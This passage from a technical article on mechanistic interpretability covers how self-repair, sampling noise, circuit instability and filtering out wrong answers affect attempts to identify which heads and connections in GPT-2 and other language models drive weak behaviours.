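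Heimersheim and Nanda apply the 70% figure to single components. If a component adds $X$ and later components compensate for $0.7X$ of it, ablating the component still has an effect of $0.3X$, which they describe as relatively large. That is true if $X$ is 3 logits, but less so if $X$ is smaller.

| Direct contribution (logits) | Visible with 70% repair | Visible with 90% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
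| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A head could supply all of a 0.4-logit margin and still have an ablation effect of only 0.04 if other components repaired 90% of the loss. Unequal repair can also reverse the ranking of heads. A head that contributes 1.0 logit with 90% repair has an ablation effect of 0.1, which is smaller than the effect of a head that contributes 0.3 logits with no repair.

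Self-repair varies too much for researchers to correct for it by dividing every effect by a fixed number such as 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families and found that repair varied between heads and, for a given head, varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

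They are still fairly optimistic about circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter much more than the rest and remain visible after partial repair, so only borderline components risk being misclassified. This argument still holds if a behaviour is weak because a few large contributions cancel. It is less reassuring if the margin comes from many small contributions, since most of the components are borderline in that case.

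#### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair doesn't involve any other head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for the change in one logit. Applied to the margin, and ignoring any fixed bias, it becomes

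$$\Delta m = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)m - \frac{S}{S'}X$$

if the replacement output contributes nothing to the margin. The positive term is the repair, and it is proportional to the original margin. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, it adds 0.07 logits to a margin of 3.56 but only 0.008 to a margin of 0.4. Weak margins therefore gain little from this kind of repair.

The amount of repair measured also depends on the metric. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the correct token, and they estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they caution against treating the figure as precise. A logit difference would leave out most of this repair. In the sentence about the bottle of milk, the same 2% change would raise the logit of "Mary" by about 0.36 but its margin over "John" by only about 0.05, because the logit of "John" rises too.

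### Do backup heads switch on?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat backup heads as dormant components that become active when the main ones fail. On their prompts, removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations and gradients as an irrelevant head, and that removing either one alone changes nothing.

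Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of an earlier component's signal, from 1 in an ordinary run, through 0 when the signal is absent, to −1 when it favours the other answer. In their account, a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which opposes the earlier signal in every run. If its own contribution is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, it contributes nothing in an ordinary run and 0.5 when the signal is gone, so it looks like a dormant backup. If its own contribution is 0.1, it contributes −0.4 in an ordinary run and 0.1 without the signal. This resembles head 10.7, which went from harmful to helpful when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Negative heads and backup heads could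 therefore follow the same rule with different constants.

Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Because the other three didn't follow it, the line may not describe every backup head. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

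It is also unclear what backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the correct name, most backup heads hardly changed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the context, backup grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. But cutting only the direct connections from these retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the signal evidently reaches the backup heads at least partly by other routes.

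Cancellation in larger models may not work as it does in GPT-2. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families, even without ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. That result doesn't conflict with the evidence on heads 10.7 and 11.10, because these heads can oppose the name movers on one answer even if whole layers don't oppose each other on average.

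### Checking a low patching effect

Since $\Delta m$ is the sum of $-X$ and $R$, a value near zero is compatible with any value of $X$. The component may be irrelevant, or later components may have made up for its loss. It may also be a backup that wasn't needed in that run. A low patching effect alone therefore can't show that a component is unimportant.

Direct logit attribution is a useful check because it requires no ablation. The researcher takes a head's output from an ordinary run, holds the normalisation fixed, and calculates how much the output adds to the margin. In the opening example, this would show both the 3.0 and the −2.6. But the method measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. The S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers, so their direct contributions greatly understate their importance. The method also misses dormant backups, and it overstates the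 net effect of a component whose output later layers cancel.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a name mover and its backup work roughly like the OR gate in the first section, so comparing noising with denoising can reveal their redundancy. The comparison is imperfect for a dormant backup, because its clean activation contains little support for the answer, and copying it into the corrupted run restores little. Copy suppression can also weaken the effect of denoising the name mover, because the negative heads suppress "Mary" once the patch promotes it.

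Joint ablation, which removes several components at once, tests directly whether one replaces another. Suppose head A adds 0.4 logits, and head B adds nothing until A is removed, and then adds 0.28. Removing A alone lowers the total by 0.12 and removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 0.4. It is hard to know which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and its three name movers have eight backups.

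Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a known set of important heads. They measure each remaining head's ablation effect with that set present and with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the starting set was the name movers. Ranking by ordinary single-head ablation did so 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure averaged 40%, so the method depends on already knowing the right heads.

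Removing many heads also puts the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, so some of the apparent repair may be a side effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. They also suggest path patching because it disturbs less of the model.

Joint ablation can also hide effects. In the opening example, removing the helpful and harmful heads together lowers the margin by only 0.4 logits, even though each group contributes several times as much. It is therefore better to sort heads by the sign of their direct contribution and test each group separately before removing both together.

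## Sampling noise and the threshold for calling a component important

A researcher estimates a head's effect by averaging it over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different average. The previous section left out this variation. When a head's true effect is small, sampling noise can hide it or make an irrelevant head look just as important.

### The standard error of an average effect

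Let $E_i$ be the patching effect on prompt $i$. If the $n$ prompts are independent and the effects have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a head's average effect is 0.05 logits and $s$, the standard deviation across prompts, is 1 logit. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.045, so the effect is about 1.1 standard errors from zero. A head whose true average effect is zero would produce an average at least that far from zero about 26% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the same effect is 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the chance falls to about 0.04%.

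Here $s$ measures how much the effect of patching varies across prompts, rather than how much the margin itself varies. The patched and unpatched runs use the same prompt, so whatever makes that prompt easy or hard for the model largely cancels when we subtract one margin from the other. If a head added exactly 0.05 logits to the margin on every prompt, $s$ would be zero and one prompt would be enough to measure the effect.

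When a model performs a behaviour weakly, its components usually have smaller effects on that behaviour, but those effects may vary just as much across prompts. For example, when indirect-object prompts repeat the correct name, GPT-2 small's mean margin falls from 3.55 to 1.23, but its margins vary slightly more. If a head's average effect fell in the same proportion as the mean margin and the spread of its effects stayed the same, a researcher would need $(3.55/1.23)^2 \approx 8.3$ times as many prompts to measure the average effect with the same relative precision.

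The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Researchers usually generate them from a few templates, and prompts from the same template tend to have similar effects. If each template supplies $k$ prompts whose effects have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$. With 500 prompts from ten templates and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, and the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.11. Adding 500 prompts from the same ten templates would lower it only to 0.10, but adding 500 from ten new templates would lower it to 0.08.

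### Testing every head at once

A test at the 5% significance level wrongly flags about 5% of the heads that have no effect. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, about seven would still be flagged by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The table applies this to GPT-2 small. Its last column gives the number of prompts needed for an effect of 0.05 logits, with a spread of 1 logit, to reach the corrected threshold.

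| Components tested | Number of tests | Expected to pass by luck at 5% | Corrected threshold (standard errors) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 7 | 3.58 | 5,100 |
| Heads at each of 15 positions | 2,160 | 108 | 4.23 | 7,200 |
| Connections | 32,491 | 1,625 | 4.81 | 9,200 |

The effect of 0.05 at 5,000 prompts easily passes an ordinary test but narrowly fails the corrected one. Even at 5,100 prompts, where an observed effect of 0.05 would just pass, a researcher would miss a true effect of this size half the time, because half of all samples give an average below the true value. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 7,800 prompts. The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Testing connections instead of heads involves over 200 times as many tests but requires fewer than twice as many prompts.

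Bonferroni is strict if the aim is only to find candidates for further study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the heads it selects. The researcher sorts the 144 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by 144, and selects every head up to and including that one.

Neither correction tests whether an effect is large enough to matter. With a million prompts, an effect of 0.005 logits would be five standard errors from zero, even though it changes the odds between two answers by only half a percent. A threshold for importance therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance level.

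### Two standard deviations from the mean head

Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. This rule compares heads with one another but doesn't account for how precisely each effect was measured, so it isn't a significance test.

If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, about 4.6% of them would lie beyond two standard deviations, so the rule would flag six or seven heads. Using more prompts wouldn't change this, because the standard deviation between heads would shrink along with the noise.

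The rule can also miss real effects. Suppose one head has an effect of 3 logits, another has an effect of 0.5, and the other 142 have none. The standard deviation across heads is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.53, so the rule misses the second head even if its effect is certain. This may be one reason why Zhang and Nanda found so few of the heads in the published indirect-object circuit. Every head they did find belonged to that circuit, so the rule probably worked well enough for picking out the largest effects.

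### How much a circuit changes with the sample

Many researchers find circuits by scoring every connection and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Edge attribution patching (EAP) makes this fast by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) treated the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it varied.

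Méloux and colleagues examined individual connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. With exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. They conclude that the signal for any one connection is weak compared with the noise.

If the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts equals its mean, noise can make an important connection look irrelevant on a single prompt. This would rarely happen with an average over 100 independent prompts, which would be about ten standard errors from zero. Noise is more likely to change the order of connections with similar effects. If two connections have true effects of 0.050 and 0.045 logits, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 prompts would rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. A circuit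 search has to set a cutoff in such a ranking, so small errors can change which connections it keeps.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search on altered sets of prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and added a third task, subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. They altered the prompts in three ways:

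- Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
- Fresh sampling generates new prompts from the same source.
- Paraphrasing rewords the prompts.

They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

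| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh sampling | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections.

The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, on which the Llama circuits have errors of 74% to 80%. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, bootstrap resampling looks even worse, with a mean index of 0.43 and an error of 38%. Paraphrasing and fresh sampling look almost the same, with mean indices of 0.75 and 0.80 and errors of 16% and 15%.

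That gap is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh sampling, so two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. With the base Llama model on indirect objects, the circuit error was 66% in the bootstrap test and 15% with fresh prompts, a difference that resampling alone can hardly explain. Méloux and colleagues had both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for this task, so the two tests may have started from different prompts. If so, the table overstates the variation that comes from sampling.

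The index also depends on the size of the circuit. GPT-2 small has an index of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit for that task has only one connection. Its indirect-object circuit has about 20 connections and an index of 0.67, so two typical circuits share about 16 connections. The instruction-tuned Llama model's indirect-object circuit has seven connections, so replacing just one would lower the index to 0.75.

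Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the single-connection circuit passes in their own bootstrap results. A fixed threshold seems too crude, since a circuit can pass because it is trivial or fail because of a few borderline connections. Reporting how often each connection appears across resamples would be more informative.

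The researcher's choices can affect the circuit as much as the data does. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and which replacement activation it uses produced two greater-than circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086. The circuits have 10 and 28 connections and share only three, yet their errors are 20% and 19%. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several such choices together with the resampling to produce 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The most frequent connection was from MLP 10 to the logits, in 91.5% of circuits, followed by MLP 9 to MLP 10, in 89.1%. Hanna and colleagues had already identified those MLPs as central to the comparison, so the best-established part of the mechanism kept appearing despite the changes.

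### A more stable score

Wu and colleagues argue that some of this instability comes from the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. Let $a_k$ be an activation at step $k$ of $K$ between the corrupted and clean inputs, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. EAP-IG and their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), combine the gradients differently:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

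EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step.

A simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows why this matters. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches. As the input changes in three equal stages, the activation on the first branch moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The branch therefore contributes 2/3 to the output. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. The second branch moves steadily, contributes 1 and gets a score of 1. EAP-IG thus ranks the first branch higher, although it contributes less. (The paper gives scores of 10/3 and 3, apparently because it drops a factor of three from both, but the order is the same.)

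Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks such branches correctly when their contributions simply add. A transformer's components also interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for them.

They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with the same three tasks. For each task, they took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. A method could achieve high overlap by choosing the same irrelevant connections every time, but CEAP's circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's. They were not consistently better at this, so CEAP's advantage is in repeatability rather than faithfulness.

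### Is variation between prompts benign?

A circuit's unfaithfulness is the distance of its recovery score from 1. Wu and colleagues call differences in unfaithfulness between prompts sample-wise variance, and they consider this variance largely benign.

A circuit chosen for the average prompt may suit some prompts better than others, so Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt. In GPT-2 small on one subject–verb template, unfaithfulness still ranged from near zero on most prompts to about 20 on the worst. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits reached about 80.

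The extreme scores came from prompts with small denominators, but the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where the behaviour was stronger.

Small denominators are only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the behaviour is stronger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the rest contribute only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose a circuit consists of the top connections. On a strong prompt, the circuit contributes 0.50 and the rest of the model contributes 0.10, so the circuit accounts for 83% of the total. On a weak prompt, the contributions are 0.10 and 0.08, so the circuit accounts for only 56%, even though the amount it leaves out is smaller.

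The circuit leaves out 44% of the model's slight preference for the right answer. This is harmless if the researcher wants to know whether the circuit's output is far from the model's, but it makes the circuit a poor explanation of why the model has that preference. The missing part also consists of many small contributions, which are the hardest to distinguish from noise.

### Where the two studies disagree

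The sources disagree most clearly about rephrasing. Wu and colleagues think that better scoring can reduce the variation from resampling, but that the variation from rephrasing is hard to remove because different templates engage different circuits. They cite Méloux and colleagues for the finding that paraphrases can change a circuit substantially. Yet in the averages above, paraphrasing changed circuits less than bootstrap resampling did, and Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording.

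The two studies made different comparisons, which probably explains much of the conflict. Méloux and colleagues rephrased a whole dataset and averaged the scores over it, so if both versions mixed several wordings, differences between templates could average out. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts from different templates. They also found a sharp split on subject–verb agreement, the task Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase.

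Méloux and colleagues see variation between prompts as a basic limit on what a single dataset can establish, while Wu and colleagues call it largely benign. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the effects of individual connections and the second is about the scores of finished circuits. Some of the spread in a connection's effect may reflect how strongly the model performs the task on each prompt. CEAP can reduce the error that comes from approximating patching with gradients, but it can't remove real differences between prompts, which exact patching would also show.

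### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap between circuits is less worrying if they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether they do, using 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the task, the model sees a random sequence of words, then part of it again, and must continue the copy. The study varied how common the words were and repeated the circuit search three times at each frequency level, with new words each time.

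The connections differed from run to run, but circuits found on one set of words generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. To check the method, the researchers trained small transformers that followed two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

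The smallest model, Pythia-70M, was the exception. Its accuracy was only 30% to 67%, while the others had at least 92.9%, and several of its results diverged from theirs. The reassuring finding is therefore best supported where accuracy is high.

The study recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. With three runs, a connection found 90% of the time would have a 97% chance of being kept, but one found 30% of the time would still have a 22% chance. More runs would separate the two better, though the study's searches already took about 736 GPU-hours.

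### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for a finished circuit. Three ask whether it is ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
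- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researcher has added to it. This test uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

GPT-2 small's indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The docstring circuit passed only minimality, and a circuit for repeating text passed minimality and independence. Two circuits that a compiler had built into small models passed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful.

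The equivalence test fails a circuit whose margin is 0.01 logits too low on every prompt, but passes one whose margin is 2 logits too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. The equivalence and independence tests also have the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so testing on too few prompts makes a circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens. Faulty circuits would be even harder to detect for a weak behaviour with noisy scores.

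The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 circuits that Shi and colleagues built from random paths through the model. The sufficiency test checks whether the real circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, presumably because those still lacked some essential part. The docstring circuit was more faithful than random circuits with 30% of its model's connections.

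A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from the literature passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, only the docstring circuit failed. The model's mean margin on the docstring task is just 0.5 logits, but this may not be the cause of the failure. The docstring model is tiny, so random circuits may often include parts of the real one.

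For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing every activation in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Random components and untrained models

Comparing a circuit with random sets of components is useful because many of those sets may also score well, which would make the circuit's score less impressive. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a physics model that classifies sprays of particles and has 16 attention heads. The paper's six-head circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Of 200 random sets of six heads, several scored above 0.93, and eight matched or beat the circuit. Counting the circuit itself among the sets gives a p-value of 9/201, or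 4.5%.

A circuit found by search also beats random sets more easily. The best-scoring of 20 random sets will on average beat about 95% of all sets. If a researcher tried many candidate circuits, a fair comparison would be with the best of the same number of random sets.

Another control is to apply the same method to a model with the same architecture but random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon when the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests.) If the method finds an equally convincing circuit in the random model, the circuit found in the trained model is weak evidence of what that model learned. This is a realistic concern, since Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work that found incompatible circuits in networks with random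 behaviour.

A model with random weights is an easy baseline to beat. In patching experiments, it also has no systematic preference between the answers, so the clean and corrupted runs barely differ and recovery scores become meaningless. Comparing raw logit effects is safer, though the two models' logits may differ in scale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block or using a partly trained model. For a weak behaviour, a checkpoint from just before the behaviour appears would be a particularly informative control, because it already has most of the model's general language ability.

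### A procedure for weak effects

These methods can be combined into a procedure for deciding which heads matter to a weak behaviour.

1. Choose the smallest effect worth reporting, and use a pilot sample to estimate the spread between prompts. These determine how many prompts the study needs. Set aside some of the prompts, preferably from separate templates, before looking at any results.
2. Patch every head on the remaining prompts and save the effect for each prompt. Then draw 1,000 bootstrap samples and recalculate the averages. The middle 95% of a head's averages gives an approximate confidence interval, with no further runs of the model. If the prompts come from a few templates, resample whole templates. For a circuit, repeat the entire search on each sample.
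3. Correct for the number of components. Benjamini–Hochberg is adequate for choosing candidates, but a final claim that rests on this sample alone should use the stricter threshold.
4. Measure the candidates again on the prompts set aside, and report those effects.
5. Compare the confirmed heads with random heads from the same layers, or the circuit with random circuits of the same size. With 200 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

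The fourth step matters because choosing the largest measured effects favours components whose effects were inflated by sampling error. With 500 prompts and a spread of 1 logit, the largest effect among 144 irrelevant heads would typically be about 0.13 logits, more than twice the real effect of 0.05 in the first example. On fresh prompts, that head's measured effect would probably fall close to zero. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests circuits on unseen prompts for a similar reason, whereas Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of evaluating circuits on the same prompts used to find them.

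Testing only ten candidates in the confirmation step also lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 3.6 standard errors to 2.8. An 80% chance of confirming an effect of 0.05 then requires about 5,300 prompts, compared with 7,800 when testing all 144 heads. Because the researcher patches only ten heads on each prompt, confirmation takes about 53,000 patched runs instead of 1.1 million.

A head that misses the threshold may still matter. With 500 prompts, an average effect of 0.05 logits has a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.14. If the model's margin is 0.4 logits, that interval includes both no effect and an effect about a third the size of the margin, so the study should report the interval and treat the head's role as unresolved.

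## Prompts the model gets wrong

A larger sample makes an average effect more precise, but the average may not describe any group of prompts. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits to the margin on the 80% of prompts the model answers correctly and subtracts 1.0 on the 20% it gets wrong. Its average effect is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.2$ logits. A small positive average can therefore come from a head that helps more than this on most prompts and does a lot of harm on the rest.

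The average also depends on how often the model fails. If the head had the same effect as before within each group, the average would be −0.1 with 40% of prompts wrong and zero with one third wrong. The same head could therefore look helpful, harmful or irrelevant, depending on how hard the prompts are.

Splitting the prompts by outcome avoids this problem but biases the comparison. A head's contribution is part of the margin, so prompts on which it happens to be low are more likely to end up in the wrong-answer group. For example, margins on the indirect-object prompts that repeat the correct name have a mean of 1.23 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and its contribution is unrelated to the rest of the margin. If everything is normally distributed, the head will average 0.28 logits on the prompts the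 model gets right and −0.08 on those it gets wrong. It will look harmful on the failures even though it works the same way on both groups. A difference between the groups is more convincing if it also correlates with a feature of the prompts themselves, such as their wording.

### One object, most of the failures

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the May 2026 audit that is the source of the 79.7% accuracy in earlier sections, found a difference of this kind. The researchers generated 300 indirect-object prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small continued each prompt by greedy decoding, and the continuation counted as correct if its first word was the right name.

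| Object in the prompt | Prompts | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Seven other objects | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

The prompts about keys make up 15% of the sample but 69% of the failures. Without them, accuracy would be 92.5%. None of the other objects had a failure rate above 16.2%, and no template's accuracy differed from the overall figure by more than 4 percentage points. A patching study that checked accuracy only by template would not show that the failures are concentrated in the prompts about keys.

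The researchers describe 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in that study is a pairwise accuracy.

The scoring rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If the right name is "Mary", then "John" and "the" both count as failures, and the audit reports no logit differences for these prompts. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, as in "the keys to the car", so the model may often have ranked "the" first while still preferring "Mary" to "John". The answer probability would then be low even though the model preferred the right name. It is equally possible that the model preferred the wrong name. The logit differences on the 45 prompts would show which happened.

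#### A feature that tracked failure

To look for a cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Theirs has 24,576 features for the residual stream entering layer 8. They averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt and compared failed prompts with successful ones. After correcting for multiple tests, they found 146 features that differed significantly.

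Feature 17,491 differed most. Its mean activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones, and its automatically generated label is about cryptographic keys. This suggests a neat explanation, in which the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and the confusion disrupts its choice of name. The researchers considered this explanation and put it through three checks:

- Ablation: they removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position. Accuracy on the prompts about keys should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other prompts didn't change.
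- Raw activations: they trained a simple classifier to predict failure. It did as well with the plain residual stream as with the 100 best features. (The scores were 0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)
- New prompts: they repeated the audit with five random seeds. The failure rate on prompts about keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first for only one seed.

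The ablation is the strongest evidence against the explanation, though it rules out only the simplest version. Several features could share the effect, or the damage could happen before layer 8. The seed check is weaker evidence than it appears, because the leading features were nearly tied in the original run. The features that replaced feature 17,491 at the top were all among that run's ten best, and they probably all respond to the same word.

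The feature appears to detect the word "keys" and little else. In the audit, it was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, exactly matching the numbers of failed and successful prompts about keys. On its own it predicts failure with a score of 0.839, compared with 0.838 for a rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys". When the researchers left out the prompts about keys, only five features still differed significantly.

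### Keeping only the correct answers

Many researchers avoid such problems by discarding prompts that the model gets wrong, as Haklay and colleagues did for indirect objects. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It filters its prompt pairs separately for each of four models, then searches on 500 of the remaining pairs with large margins.

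That study also repeated the search on the 3,076 pairs that passed the filter for all four models, and again found a circuit with faithfulness above 85% in each model. The result doesn't depend on selecting prompts separately for each model. But the shared set excludes even more pairs than the original sets, so this check can't show whether the circuits work on the rejected pairs.

Other researchers filter whole tasks. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) grades a dataset green, yellow or red before a circuit search, partly on whether the model answers correctly often enough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, study each model only on tasks where its accuracy is reasonable. They argue that studying a circuit is meaningful only if the model reliably shows the behaviour.

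Researchers have good reasons to filter out prompts the model gets wrong. If the mechanism doesn't operate on the failed prompts, including them dilutes its measured effect. Failed prompts also have negative margins, which can make recovery scores for individual prompts meaningless. A researcher who wants to know how the model reaches the right answer may reasonably study only the cases in which it does.

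### When correct answers are guesses

The main objection to filtering is that a correct answer doesn't have to come from the mechanism under study. Suppose a model knows the answer on a share $k$ of prompts and picks at random among $n$ options on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the share of prompts on which the model knows the answer, and from that follows the share of correct answers that are guesses:

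$$k = \frac{na-1}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{guessed share} = \frac{1-a}{(n-1)\,a}$$

GPT-2 medium has an accuracy of 49.6% on Colored Objects, a task about naming an object's colour, with three options per prompt. If the model picks an option at random whenever it can't work out the answer, then out of 1,000 prompts it would work out 244, guess another 252 correctly and get 504 wrong. A researcher who kept only the 496 correct prompts would have a dataset on which the model has perfect accuracy, but about half of the answers would be lucky guesses.

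The table applies the same formulas to tasks from earlier sections.

| Prompts | Options | Accuracy | Known | Guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, ordinary | 2 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| Indirect object, correct name repeated | 2 | 76.6% | 53% | 31% |
| Docstring, extra arguments | 6 | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Colored Objects | 3 | 49.6% | 24% | 51% |

By this estimate, filtering does almost no harm on ordinary indirect-object prompts. It does much more when accuracy is close to the chance level.

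These figures are illustrations, not measurements, because nobody has shown that the models work this way. GPT-2 always gives the same logits for the same prompt, so a "guess" here means something unrelated to the task decides the answer. The model could also have weak evidence on every prompt. If the correct option's score were on average 0.54 standard deviations above each rival's, with independent normal noise in all three scores, accuracy would again be about 49.6%, but there would be no sharp line between known and guessed answers. Filtering would then keep the prompts on which the noise helped, so the evidence would look stronger than it is.

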